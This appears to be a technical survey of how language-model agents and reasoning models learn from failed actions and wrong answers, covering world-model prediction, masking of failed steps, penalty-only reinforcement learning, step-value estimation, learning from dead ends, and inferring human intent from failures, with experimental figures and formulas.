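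Both methods beat imitation on every benchmark with all three models, though some margins are tiny. On WebArena-Lite, which has only 165 tasks, prediction gained four more successes. Reflection did best on travel planning, where the agent must satisfy several constraints at once. Prediction did best in the shop with two of the three models, perhaps because the shop's pages respond so consistently.

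The benefit was sometimes larger in unfamiliar settings. In ALFWorld, prediction raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 80.5% to 85.9% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 63.3% to 78.1% on less familiar ones. This would make sense if the extra experience covers situations that the demonstrations leave out.

The agent also needed fewer demonstrations. In WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations, or about 200 shopping trips, beat imitation with all 1,571. In ALFWorld, half were enough. But the agent had to interact more with the environment itself. In WebShop, it tried about seven actions for every step the human shoppers took, and it had to return to the same page for each one.

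Much of the advantage remained after reinforcement learning. The small model's success rate in WebShop rose to 82.0% when reinforcement learning followed imitation, 92.2% when it followed prediction and 89.8% when it followed reflection. Reinforcement learning alone reached only 3.9%. Prediction's lead over imitation shrank from 18 points to 10, but the model trained on prediction failed less than half as often as the one trained on imitation. Zhang and colleagues write that the advantage never reverses, which is true of their averages but not of every test. On one set of search questions, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 after imitation and reinforcement learning, while the versions with early experience scored 45.9 and 46.5.

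A later replication found much smaller gains. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, trained the same kind of model on ALFWorld and measured 82.5% for imitation, 83.1% for prediction and 83.3% for reflection, differences within the margin of error. Their imitation baseline was stronger than the original one, which left less room for improvement. Reflection still seemed to help in unfamiliar settings, where it reached 82.3%, compared with 77.6% for imitation. The benefit therefore depends a good deal on how well the imitator is trained.

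### What the website teaches and what the expert teaches

In one customer-service task, the model called a function named "find_user_id_by_name_and_zip", and the system responded that the action was unknown. The real name doesn't include "and". No expert recording would have shown this error, because an expert uses the right name every time.

Most outcomes don't show so clearly whether the action was right. In WebShop, a customer reaches the thank-you page after buying either the right headphones or the wrong ones. The page displays a score, but the summary that the model trained on leaves it out. The outcomes show what each click does, and the expert's choice indicates which click to prefer. In the prediction method, the model learns that preference in the second stage, when it copies the expert. In the reflection method, the prompt supplies it.

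Zhang and colleagues also tried using the same alternatives only as rejected answers. With direct preference optimization, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to make the expert's action more probable than each alternative, without showing it what the alternatives led to. Its success rate on WebShop was 53.1%, compared with 58.6% for prediction and 47.3% for imitation. Training collapsed within tens of steps, so the 53.1% comes from the best version saved before then.

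An alternative action can be as good as the expert's. In an ALFWorld task, the agent has to put two books on a bed and is standing at a desk with three books. The expert takes book 3. If the agent tries book 1 instead, preference training makes that equally good action less probable, and reflection requires the model to invent a fault in it. The prediction target is still correct, because it is only that the agent is now holding book 1.

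This may also explain the effect of $K$, the number of alternatives the agent tried at each state. Prediction kept improving as $K$ grew, but reflection worked best with two to four alternatives. A longer list more often contains another action that would have succeeded, and small models struggle to compare many outcomes at once.

Explanations also have to be based on observed outcomes. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any others, and then trained on those explanations, its success rate in WebShop fell to 25.0%, far below plain imitation. It reached 58.2% when the explanations drew on the outcomes it had observed.

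### Sokoban and the random mover

In early experience, the agent never goes more than one step off an expert's path. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) worked without an expert in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* Their main test was the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, in which the player can't pull a box back. The model receives the board as a string of symbols, unlike most of its training text.

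Chen and colleagues measured Pass@k, the share of puzzles for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Plain reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its Pass@8 from 47.3% to 34.0%. If all puzzles were equally hard, a model that succeeds in 25.6% of attempts would solve about 91% of them at least once in eight tries. The much lower Pass@8 means the model solved some puzzles on almost every attempt and never solved most of the others. They call this exploration collapse. It also occurred in a frozen-lake game and in Sudoku, but not in ALFWorld or WebShop, which describe their states in ordinary English.

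Their remedy, SPA, starts by having the model play the game. At each turn the model describes the board, makes a plan, predicts the next board and chooses its moves. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true boards from the simulator, then train the model on the corrected text before reinforcement learning begins. They also add the coordinates of the player, the box and the target to every board.

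| Training in Sokoban | One attempt | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 47.3% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.0% |
| With coordinates | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| With coordinates, after five passes over its own attempts | 59.8% | 69.5% |
| The same, with the model's own guesses left uncorrected | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| With coordinates, after five passes over random moves | 20.2% | 50.0% |
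| With coordinates, after one pass over random moves | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Most of the improvement from 25.6% to 59.8% came from the coordinates. Pretraining on the model's own attempts added 7 percentage points to single-attempt success and 16 to Pass@8. This pretraining helped more in the frozen-lake game, where it raised single-attempt success from 27.6% to 70.9%.

Random moves hurt performance. Even after five passes, single-attempt success was 20.2%, below plain reinforcement learning and far below the 52.7% for a model with coordinates and no pretraining. This seems to contradict the result from Zhang and colleagues, whose prediction method beat imitation in ALFWorld using only random alternatives.

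The two experiments differ in what the model learned from a random move. Zhang and colleagues gave the model the action and trained it only to predict the outcome. Chen and colleagues trained it to produce the whole turn, including the move, so their model also learned to imitate a random player. They also replaced the model's reasoning in every random turn with the same sentence, "I will push the box to the target", which was usually false. Their model may have performed worse because it copied bad moves and meaningless reasoning, not because it learned what random moves do.

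The random moves also started from different places. In ALFWorld, each one started from a state on an expert's route, whereas a random Sokoban player wanders and probably spends little time near the pushes that solve the puzzle. Gaggar and colleagues similarly found that, for robots, a noisy expert provided better training data than a uniform sweep of the workspace. An experiment that trained only on the outcomes of random Sokoban moves would show how much each difference matters.

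More exploration isn't always better. In Sokoban, agents from stronger SPA runs visited fewer distinct states than agents from weaker runs (25 versus 40), but 48% of those states lay on a successful path, compared with 12.5% for the weaker runs. The training also didn't transfer from Sokoban to the frozen-lake game, where a Sokoban-trained agent did no better than an untrained one. Chen and colleagues report single runs, and their method depends on a simulator that reveals the true state, which websites don't do.

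### Should an agent learn to predict its tools?

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, advises against training them on the text that their tools return, arguing that they learn to make up search results and web pages instead of calling the tool and reading the answer. The usual remedy is to keep tool results in the model's context but leave them out of the loss.

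Some evidence supports this concern. Yu and colleagues let a model with 7 billion parameters act in ALFWorld, then trained it to reproduce the observed results word for word. Its success rate dropped from 13.0% to 2.8%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 80.4%, about the same as the 81.0% reached without the extra stage. The Sokoban model also got worse right after its pretraining, but reinforcement learning more than made up for the loss.

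Yu and colleagues had better results when they rewarded the model for getting the meaning right. The model reasons about an action and predicts the next state $\hat s$. Another network $E$ turns the prediction and the true next state $s$ into vectors, and the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } 1-\cos\bigl(E(\hat s),E(s)\bigr)<\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Differences in wording that don't change the meaning cost little. This training uses no expert data and no reward for completing the task, yet it raised success in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. With ordinary reinforcement learning afterwards, the model reached 87.9%.

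That beats the 83.3% the same researchers got from reflection on expert data, but the comparison is uneven because the model trained by reflection had no reinforcement learning afterwards. On a customer-service benchmark, prediction followed by reinforcement learning scored 43.7%, compared with 38.0% for plain reinforcement learning and 45.0% for reflection.

A failed action adds little to training if the agent can already predict its result. In ALFWorld, 43.2% of the model's actions were invalid, and the environment returns "Nothing happens" after each invalid action. A model can learn to predict that message without learning anything about the household, so the researchers discarded most of the transitions that a briefly trained model could already predict. Without this filtering, the success rate fell to 2.9%. Skipping it did little harm when they used scripted attempts with no invalid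 actions.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, dropped the separate stage. Reinforcement learning already produces a record of actions and their results, so they train on both at once. For a group $g$ of attempts at the same task, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_g=\mathcal L_{\text{RL}}+\left[1-\frac{\bar R_g}{R_{\max}}\right]_+\mathcal L_{\text{predict}}$$

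where $\bar R_g$ is the average return of the group and $R_{\max}$ the highest possible return. The weight on prediction is 1 if every attempt earns nothing, 0.5 if half of them earn the maximum and the rest nothing, and 0 if all of them do. This puts to use groups in which every attempt fails, which would otherwise teach the policy nothing, as in Zhu and colleagues' robot training.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding outcome prediction to reinforcement learning raised WebShop success from 60.6% to 68.6%. In a test on ALFWorld, it increased training time by only about 2%. The gain was largest for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which almost never earned a reward with plain reinforcement learning and ended at 4.0%, but reached 62.2% when it also predicted outcomes.

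To test whether the model was learning what its actions do, the researchers shuffled the data to pair each action with another action's outcome. The success rate was 61.2%, almost the same as without prediction, so the gain depended on pairing actions with their own outcomes.

The form of the prediction loss also mattered. With the ordinary loss, which is $-\log p$ for a word with probability $p$, WebShop success was 57.2%, lower than with no prediction at all. Web pages contain product codes and other strings that nobody could predict, the textual equivalent of a noisy TV. The ordinary loss has a gradient of size $1-p$ with respect to the word's logit. Lu and colleagues use $1-p$ as the loss, which reduces the gradient to $p(1-p)$, and they stop training on a word once its probability passes 20%. For a word with a 1% probability, the gradient is 0.99 with the ordinary loss and about 0.01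 with theirs. But a low probability can also mean that the model hasn't learned something yet, and with their loss it will learn that slowly too.

These experiments suggest that the warning in *What Broke & Why* applies mainly to copying results word for word, but they don't refute it, because none of them measured how often an agent invents a tool's output. In the customer-service tests by Yu and colleagues, learning to predict meaning cut the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist, from 24.9% to 8.8%.

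### Predicting only the pitfalls

All these methods change the agent's own network, which developers who rent a model over the internet can't do. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a second model to advise it. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Before each step, the agent proposes an action, the second model predicts the result, and the agent may then revise the action.

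Predicting only the next observation raised success slightly, from 54.6% to 58.5% in ScienceWorld and from 72.7% to 73.1% in WebArena-Lite. Forecasting up to the next subgoal raised it further, to 66.7% and 74.1%, while forecasting the whole remaining task lowered success in WebArena-Lite. Of the advice that made the agent change its action, 77% was a warning about a failure or a dead end, compared with 29% of the advice that made no difference.

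They therefore trained the adviser to comment only when it expects trouble:

1. The agent attempts each training task three times.
2. Another language model compares a successful attempt with a failed one, finds the steps where the failed attempt went wrong, and writes a warning for each.
3. The adviser trains to give these warnings at those steps and to output "pass" elsewhere.
4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the adviser when the agent completes the task.

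The agent's success rose to 78.9% in ScienceWorld and 80.4% in WebArena-Lite. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the figures were 71.4% and 75.0%, only slightly better than the 70.2% and 73.3% achieved by showing the agent the record of a similar task it had already solved. So the failed attempts alone gave the adviser only a modest advantage, and most of its lead came from learning which warnings help. The trained adviser also helped other models, including larger and smaller versions of Claude.

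To find pitfalls for the adviser, the researchers had to know which attempts had succeeded, which early experience doesn't require. A click has an outcome whatever the agent is trying to do, but whether it is a pitfall depends on the goal. The adviser therefore combines a world model with something closer to a value function.

The adviser also has to warn often enough. Most steps in the training data are harmless, and an adviser trained on every step warned at only 3% of steps in ScienceWorld. When trained on equal numbers of warnings and passes, it warned at 26% of steps, and the agent's success rate rose from 67.2% to 72.3%.

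### Keeping the mistake but not copying it

Even a successful attempt may contain failed actions. In one ALFWorld example, an agent that has to put a book on a sofa picks up the book, tries to close a side table, gets the response "Nothing happens", and then puts the book on the sofa. An agent trained to imitate this attempt also learns to try closing side tables.

Kruengkrai and Yoshino (2025), in *Teaching Text Agents to Learn Sequential Decision Making from Failure*, left the failed action in the record but gave it no weight in training. For an attempt of $T$ steps, their agent maximizes

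$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\log p_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything that happened before step $t$, and $A_t$ is 0 if the environment returned a failure message and 1 otherwise. The agent doesn't learn to close the side table, but it does learn what to do after having tried.

A small model started from 42 expert demonstrations and collected the rest of its training data itself. Training on all actions in its successful attempts gave 76% success in familiar scenes and 68% in new ones. Keeping the failed actions in the record but ignoring them in the loss raised these rates to 82% and 76%. Deleting the failed actions entirely gave 79% and 74%, so keeping them as context seems to have helped a little. But deleting them worked slightly better on instructions that people had written in their own words.

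The researchers also used attempts that failed altogether. They paired a failed attempt with a successful one at the same goal and inserted the actions found only in the failed attempt into the successful one, each followed by "Nothing happens". This raised success to 87% and 78%. Some of the inserted actions may have worked when the agent first took them, so the spliced records can misstate what actions do. The policy still benefited because it learned to carry on after setbacks, but a world model trained to predict the results in those records would have learned the errors.

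*Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses a similar technique in preference training. One variant inserts a wrong tool call and the agent's correction just before one of the expert's steps, and keeps the expert's step as the preferred answer. In its example, an agent looks up a customer, searches for a product using the customer's number, gets an error, and then has to request the customer's order as the expert did. The wrong call always uses a real tool, so the agent never sees an invented tool in its own history.

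Programming agents need a more careful definition of failure. *SWE-Lego* (2026) trains models to fix software bugs. It searches recorded attempts for error messages and excludes the steps that caused them from the loss, which improved performance by more than 2 percentage points. The method makes an exception for errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests. An agent that deliberately triggers a crash to see where it happens has succeeded, and training should encourage it to do so again.

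*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same masking within a single answer. It keeps a wrong first answer in the text but excludes it from the loss, and trains the model on the critique and revision that follow.

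## Wrong answers in the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. On a maths problem, its actions are steps of working, and the next state is always the old text plus the new step. The model has almost no environment to predict, so a wrong answer mainly teaches it the value of each step, which is how likely that step is to lead to a right answer.

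Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) split this training in two. They trained one copy of a model only on its right answers, making every token (a word or part of one) in them more probable, and another only on its wrong answers, making every token in them less probable. Each copy made eight attempts at each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

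The table shows Pass@k, the measure used in the Sokoban experiments, for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. AIME is a harder competition. GRPO is a standard algorithm that learns from both correct and wrong answers.

| Training | MATH, k=1 | MATH, k=8 | MATH, k=256 | AIME 2025, k=1 | AIME 2025, k=256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
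| Penalties only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Penalties, with rewards at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

With one attempt per problem, training only on penalties worked almost as well as GRPO, although the model never trained on a right answer. With 256 attempts, the model trained only on penalties failed on 3.1% of MATH problems, the same as before training, while the model trained only on rewards failed on 8.8%. So on MATH, penalties helped the model solve problems in fewer attempts but did not increase the number it could solve within 256. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to two problems.

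### Where the probability goes

A penalty tells the model what not to write, so why does it make right answers more likely? At each position the network gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the model picks token $y$ and the answer turns out wrong. Training then lowers $\pi_y$, which depends on the logits as follows:

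$$\frac{\partial \pi_y}{\partial z_y}=\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \frac{\partial \pi_y}{\partial z_v}=-\pi_y\pi_v\quad(v\ne y)$$

A step of size $\eta$ in the direction that lowers $\pi_y$ therefore changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_y=-\eta\,\pi_y(1-\pi_y),\qquad \Delta z_v=+\eta\,\pi_y\pi_v$$

The penalty lowers the logit of the chosen token and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities. A reward does the opposite.

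For example, suppose a model has to solve $x^2-5x+6=0$ and considers three first words. "Factor" and "Complete" (the square) both lead to the answer, while "Divide" leads nowhere. With $\eta=1$, a single update has these effects:

| First word | Before | After penalizing "Divide" | After rewarding "Factor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide | 50% | 39.6% | 40.4% |
| Factor | 40% | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Complete | 10% | 10.7% | 9.5% |

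Both updates raise the probability of "Factor" by about the same amount. But the reward also lowers the probability of "Complete", which would have worked too. After many such rewards, the model may have only one method left, which would explain why training on rewards alone did so badly with 256 attempts.

The effect of the penalty depends heavily on the probabilities the model already assigned. "Factor" was four times as likely as "Complete" before the penalty and is about 4.6 times as likely after it. If completing the square were the only method that worked, almost all the probability taken from "Divide" would have gone to another mistake.

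Penalizing a wrong solution also barely changes the probabilities of common phrases in it, because the factor $\pi_y(1-\pi_y)$ is small for words the model already gives a high probability. The factor is about 0.01 for a word with a probability of 99%, compared with 0.25 for a word at 50%.

### When penalties destabilize training

Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined after hundreds of steps of training on penalties alone, and that mixing in weak rewards prevented the decline. They worked mainly with Qwen models, which already reason well about mathematics.

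*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on three models and reached a less favourable conclusion. On a Qwen maths model, penalties alone only matched ordinary training at 32 attempts. A model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one got worse with either penalties or rewards alone, and improved only with both. A general Qwen model trained with penalties alone did not improve steadily and eventually produced garbled text. Each penalty moves probability to other tokens, and without rewards nothing directly keeps it on the good ones.

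Tang and colleagues confirmed that penalties preserve variety. Models trained on penalties produced the most word sequences they had never used before, and models trained on rewards produced the fewest. The best balance in their tests gave rewards half the weight of penalties, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave rewards a tenth of the weight.

The formula above also understates how strong penalties are in practice. Standard algorithms divide a token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote it, which removes the factor $\pi_y$ from the update. For a token with a probability of 1%, the push on its logit is then proportional to 0.99 instead of 0.0099. Consistent with this, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) traces instability in search agents partly to penalties on wrong answers to which the model gave a low probability.

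GRPO can also magnify penalties. It scores each attempt relative to its group, using the same formula as the robot method WMPO. If seven of eight attempts are right, each right attempt scores about +0.38 and the wrong one about −2.65. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) warns that, as a model improves, such rare but large penalties can make training unstable.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) reports a related failure when developers try to shorten reasoning. Penalizing the length of wrong answers led to collapse at every weight tested, even 0.01. Penalizing only the length of right answers avoided collapse in one run but not in another.

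Penalties may nevertheless be safer than rewards when a checker can show that an answer is wrong but not that it is right. For example, a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes that models in such cases learn only from confident failures, without being directly rewarded for answers that pass.

### Finding the step that went wrong

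A wrong solution may contain nine good steps and one bad one, but a penalty for the wrong answer applies to all ten. GRPO partly corrects this by comparing attempts in a group. Their scores add up to zero, so they cancel out for a step that appears in every attempt. With penalties alone, that step would be penalized for every failure and never rewarded. But GRPO still penalizes a good step that happens to appear only in failed attempts.

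Penalizing wrong answers can also hold back right answers that resemble them. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the penalty sometimes made right answers less likely, or hardly more likely. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible for this effect improved results in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

An earlier study tried to locate the mistake itself. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, estimated the value $Q_i$ of the $i$-th step by letting the model finish the solution from there several times and checking the answers. The advantage of a step is the change it makes:

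$$A_i=Q_i-Q_{i-1}$$

If 80% of continuations succeed after the second step and none after the third, the third step has an advantage of −0.8. Their main method has four stages:

1. The model produces eight wrong solutions to each problem.
2. It continues each solution from every step, and the researchers estimate how likely at least one of five continuations is to succeed.
3. They find the first step at which this chance is lowest, which they call the "first pit".
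4. They cut the solution off after that step and train the model to prefer a correct solution to the shortened wrong one.

The last stage uses direct preference optimization, the method that collapsed when researchers applied it to web agents' alternative actions. Cutting the solution off after the pit keeps later steps out of the rejected text, but good steps before the pit remain in it. In a stricter version, both solutions share the same beginning and differ only in the next step. Setlur and colleagues prove that training on suitably chosen pairs of this kind is equivalent to reinforcement learning that weights each step by $e^{A_i/\beta}$, where $A_i$ is the step's advantage and $\beta$ controls how strongly it counts.

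They report that adding wrong solutions to the training data gave about the same accuracy as imitating correct solutions to eight times as many problems. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the new problems and solutions, and two models with 7 billion parameters learned from them. Part of the gain came from the model's own correct solutions, since training on those alone had the same effect as doubling the data.

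The eightfold figure refers to the amount of data, and the corresponding reduction in errors is much smaller. With imitation, the error rate fell with the amount of data $D$ roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K's school problems and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. At those rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The eightfold figure also doesn't account for computation. With six steps per solution and five continuations per step, eight wrong solutions require 240 continuations for a single problem.

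The results depended heavily on how Setlur and colleagues compared solutions. When they paired whole right solutions with whole wrong ones, the model did no better than with imitation.

Step values can also reveal bad steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a 100-dollar wallet, and her relatives give her 45 dollars. The model's solution doubles 100 to 200 for no reason, then ignores the result and correctly concludes that she needs 5 dollars more. Imitating this solution would teach the model to repeat the useless step, but the step can be identified by its low advantage.

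The method fails if the model has already memorized its training problems. In a path-finding puzzle, an overtrained model gave the critical step a high value because it had memorized how to finish from there. Training on its mistakes then worked no better than imitation, whereas models with less prior training improved sharply.

The later *InT* (2026) uses fewer continuations to look for the mistake. The model compares its solution with a reference solution, identifies the first wrong step and proposes a replacement. Continuing from the replacement solved more hard problems than starting afresh or giving the model hints. But the method requires a reference solution, whereas Setlur and colleagues' value estimates need only the final answer.

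### Mistakes followed by corrections

A model can also learn from reading mistakes that the text then corrects. Ye, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They generated school-style problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school. The typical mistake is to start on a quantity before working out everything it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes into correct solutions and followed each mistake with a marker meaning "go back".

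All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those whose data included mistakes trained on fewer problems. The average accuracies below cover both familiar problems and problems longer than any in training. The percentages in the first column are the chance of inserting a mistake before each step.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 91.8% |
| With mistakes (20%) | 96.2% |
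| With mistakes (50%) | 97.5% |
| With later steps presented as mistakes (10%) | 95.5% |
| With later steps presented as mistakes (50%) | 74.6% |

On one set of the hardest problems, including mistakes in the training data at a rate of 50% raised accuracy from 78% to 94%. The model didn't learn to make these mistakes because each wrong step was still less probable than a right one. For example, suppose two possible next steps are right and eight are wrong, and half of the recorded steps are wrong. Each right step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most probable step still gets it right. The model trained with mistakes at a rate of 20% went back less than 0.3 times per problem on average.

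Kruengkrai and Yoshino's household agent did better when training ignored the failed actions in its records, but ignoring mistakes made almost no difference here. At a mistake rate of 20%, average accuracy was 96.3% when training ignored the mistakes and 96.2% when it didn't. The marker is probably part of the reason, because it withdraws every mistake before the solution continues.

With ordinary text, it is easier to present later steps as mistakes than to work out what a real mistake would be. But some of those later steps would have been good at that point, so when this was done at a high rate, the model presumably learned to withdraw good steps too.

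Detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. Ye and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal state of a model that had been trained only on correct solutions. The classifier identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But letting the model retry whenever the classifier detected a mistake raised accuracy on one hard set only from 78% to 80%, while pretraining on mistakes raised it to about 95%.

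Light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added weights, didn't teach correction either. With a 20% mistake rate, average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%. Retraining all the weights worked but took as much data as pretraining. Ye and colleagues concluded that developers should include corrected mistakes in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K1.5, two models from 2025, as evidence that reinforcement learning can also lead a model to reflect on its own working, though those models may have seen corrections in their pretraining text.

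### Dead ends in a number game

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) left whole failed searches in the training data. They used Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. To make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44, a player can compute 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. A recorded search for the same target goes through 31 operations, most of them dead ends, before it succeeds.

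The researchers trained one model on the best solutions to 500,000 problems and another on searches for solutions to the same problems. Only 57% of the searches reached the target, so the second model was trained on far fewer correct solutions, but it solved 51.27% of new problems, compared with 25.73% for the first. Further training for correctness added about 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved models also solved about 4% of a set of problems that none of the search programs used to make the data had solved.

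The comparison gave the search model more chances, because it could try dozens of operations in one answer while the other model had to be right the first time. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation at test time. The model trained only on solutions used it to make many independent attempts, and succeeded if any was right. It then beat the search model at Countdown but lost to it at Sudoku.

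Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to search depth. A Countdown solution with four numbers has three operations, so starting again takes little work. A hard Sudoku has about 61 empty cells. If a model filled each cell correctly 95% of the time, only about 4% of attempts would contain no mistakes, so going back to fix a mistake is better than starting again.

The search model had also copied the inefficient order of the searches it learned from, and making it larger didn't help at Countdown. After reinforcement learning, it no longer kept to that order and solved nearly 70% of new Countdown problems, compared with 57% for the search program that produced its training data. Reinforcement learning also made the model trained only on solutions better at single attempts, but its attempts became so alike that making many of them no longer helped much. Learning from dead ends seems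 to have been most useful as preparation for reinforcement learning.

### When every attempt fails

Like WMPO, GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all attempts at it get the same score. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ contains both successes and failures is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, the chance of getting both right and wrong answers is about 80% at a success rate of $p=0.18$ but only 8% at $p=0.01$. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore treats success rates between roughly 0.18 and 0.82 as the range in which GRPO learns reliably. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that models did worse when they failed every attempt on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. Weaker models fail more often anyway, so this correlation doesn't show how much the lost training signal matters.

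Zhu and colleagues' method of training on penalties alone does not compare answers within a group, so eight wrong answers still produce eight penalties. But the penalties apply to good and bad steps alike, with no correct answer in the group to offset them.

Developers can instead make the problem easier. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the beginning of a reference solution and adjusts its length until some attempts succeed. This made many hopeless problems learnable. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists other remedies, including moving attempts to more useful problems and using the right answer to revise failed attempts.

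Failed attempts with the same score can reveal different problems. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at a problem by a model that could run code. Four used up their allowance of 8,192 tokens without running any, and a fifth ran out after one failed call. The other three ran code until they reached the limit of eight turns, then settled on a program with a flawed design. The first four needed to start running code, while the last three needed a different program. GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero because they all scored zero. The proposed method instead shows a teacher what went wrong, and the teacher then guides the model.

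## Inferring what people want from their failures

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but most of what people want from machines can't be checked this way. An AI system can instead try to infer human preferences by watching what people do, though it has to learn from people who sometimes fail.

### A hand that slips

Even toddlers can tell what someone is trying to do when the attempt fails. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects made in his laboratory so that they would be new to every child. One was a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, and another was a cylinder with a loop of beads that fitted inside. Ten children watched an adult complete each action three times. Ten others watched him fail at each action three times, with his hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell or the beads falling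 just outside the cylinder. He didn't describe the task or look disappointed. Another ten saw him handle the objects without attempting the actions, and the last ten saw no demonstration.

Children who had seen only failures performed the intended action in 40 of 50 trials, about as often as those who had seen it succeed (38 of 50). The two control groups did so in 10 and 12 trials. The children who had seen failures didn't need to experiment first and took about five seconds on average.

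In a second experiment, 30 children saw a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and 30 saw a machine's pincers make the same movements. Afterwards, 60% of the first group pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of the second. But no group saw the machine succeed, so the reason for the difference is unclear. The children may have thought that machines don't try to do things, or they may not copy machines at all.

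How differently infants respond to people and machines may also depend on the machine. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants* reviews studies in which infants as young as 6.5 months identified the goals of a humanoid robot, though 17-month-olds followed a robot's gaze less often than a person's.

A simpler explanation of the first experiment is that the failed attempts showed the children which parts go together. The machine's result is evidence against this for the dumbbell, but Meltzoff didn't test the machine with the other objects. Psychologists disagree about how much infants reason when they imitate. According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn*, infants tend to copy an adult's result but not the method if the method looked accidental, for example because the adult said "Whoops". In a different task, *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two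 Simple Behaviors* found no evidence that infants reason about why an adult chose an odd method. *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation* (Buttelmann and Zmyj, 2012) disputes the evidence for a rival account, in which infants imitate when their posture resembles the adult's and the action has a visible effect.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A common version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features:

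$$R(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a)$$

For a driver, the features $\phi_k$ might be minutes on the road and collisions. The algorithm guesses the weights $w_k$, computes a good policy for them, and compares how often each feature occurs under that policy and in the demonstrations. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

Many reward functions fit the same record of behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any record, because it makes all behaviour equally good. To narrow the choice, researchers usually assume that the demonstrator acts almost perfectly, for instance by choosing each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. A larger $\beta$ makes serious mistakes rarer. This assumption allows for random mistakes, but the algorithm interprets a mistake that someone keeps making as a preference.

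Suppose a visitor enters a building where one corridor leads to a café and the other to a library. She wants coffee but ends up at the library. An observer who doesn't know what she wants starts out giving each room even odds. If $c$ is the probability that a visitor reaches the room they want, then

$$P(\text{wanted the café}\mid\text{went to the library})=1-c$$

One observer assumes that visitors know the building and go the right way 95% of the time, so he concludes that the visitor almost certainly wanted the library. Another observer knows that the reception desk hands out an old floor plan with the two rooms swapped, and that 80% of visitors follow it. She therefore sets $c$ to 0.2 and concludes from the same trip that there is an 80% chance the visitor wanted the café.

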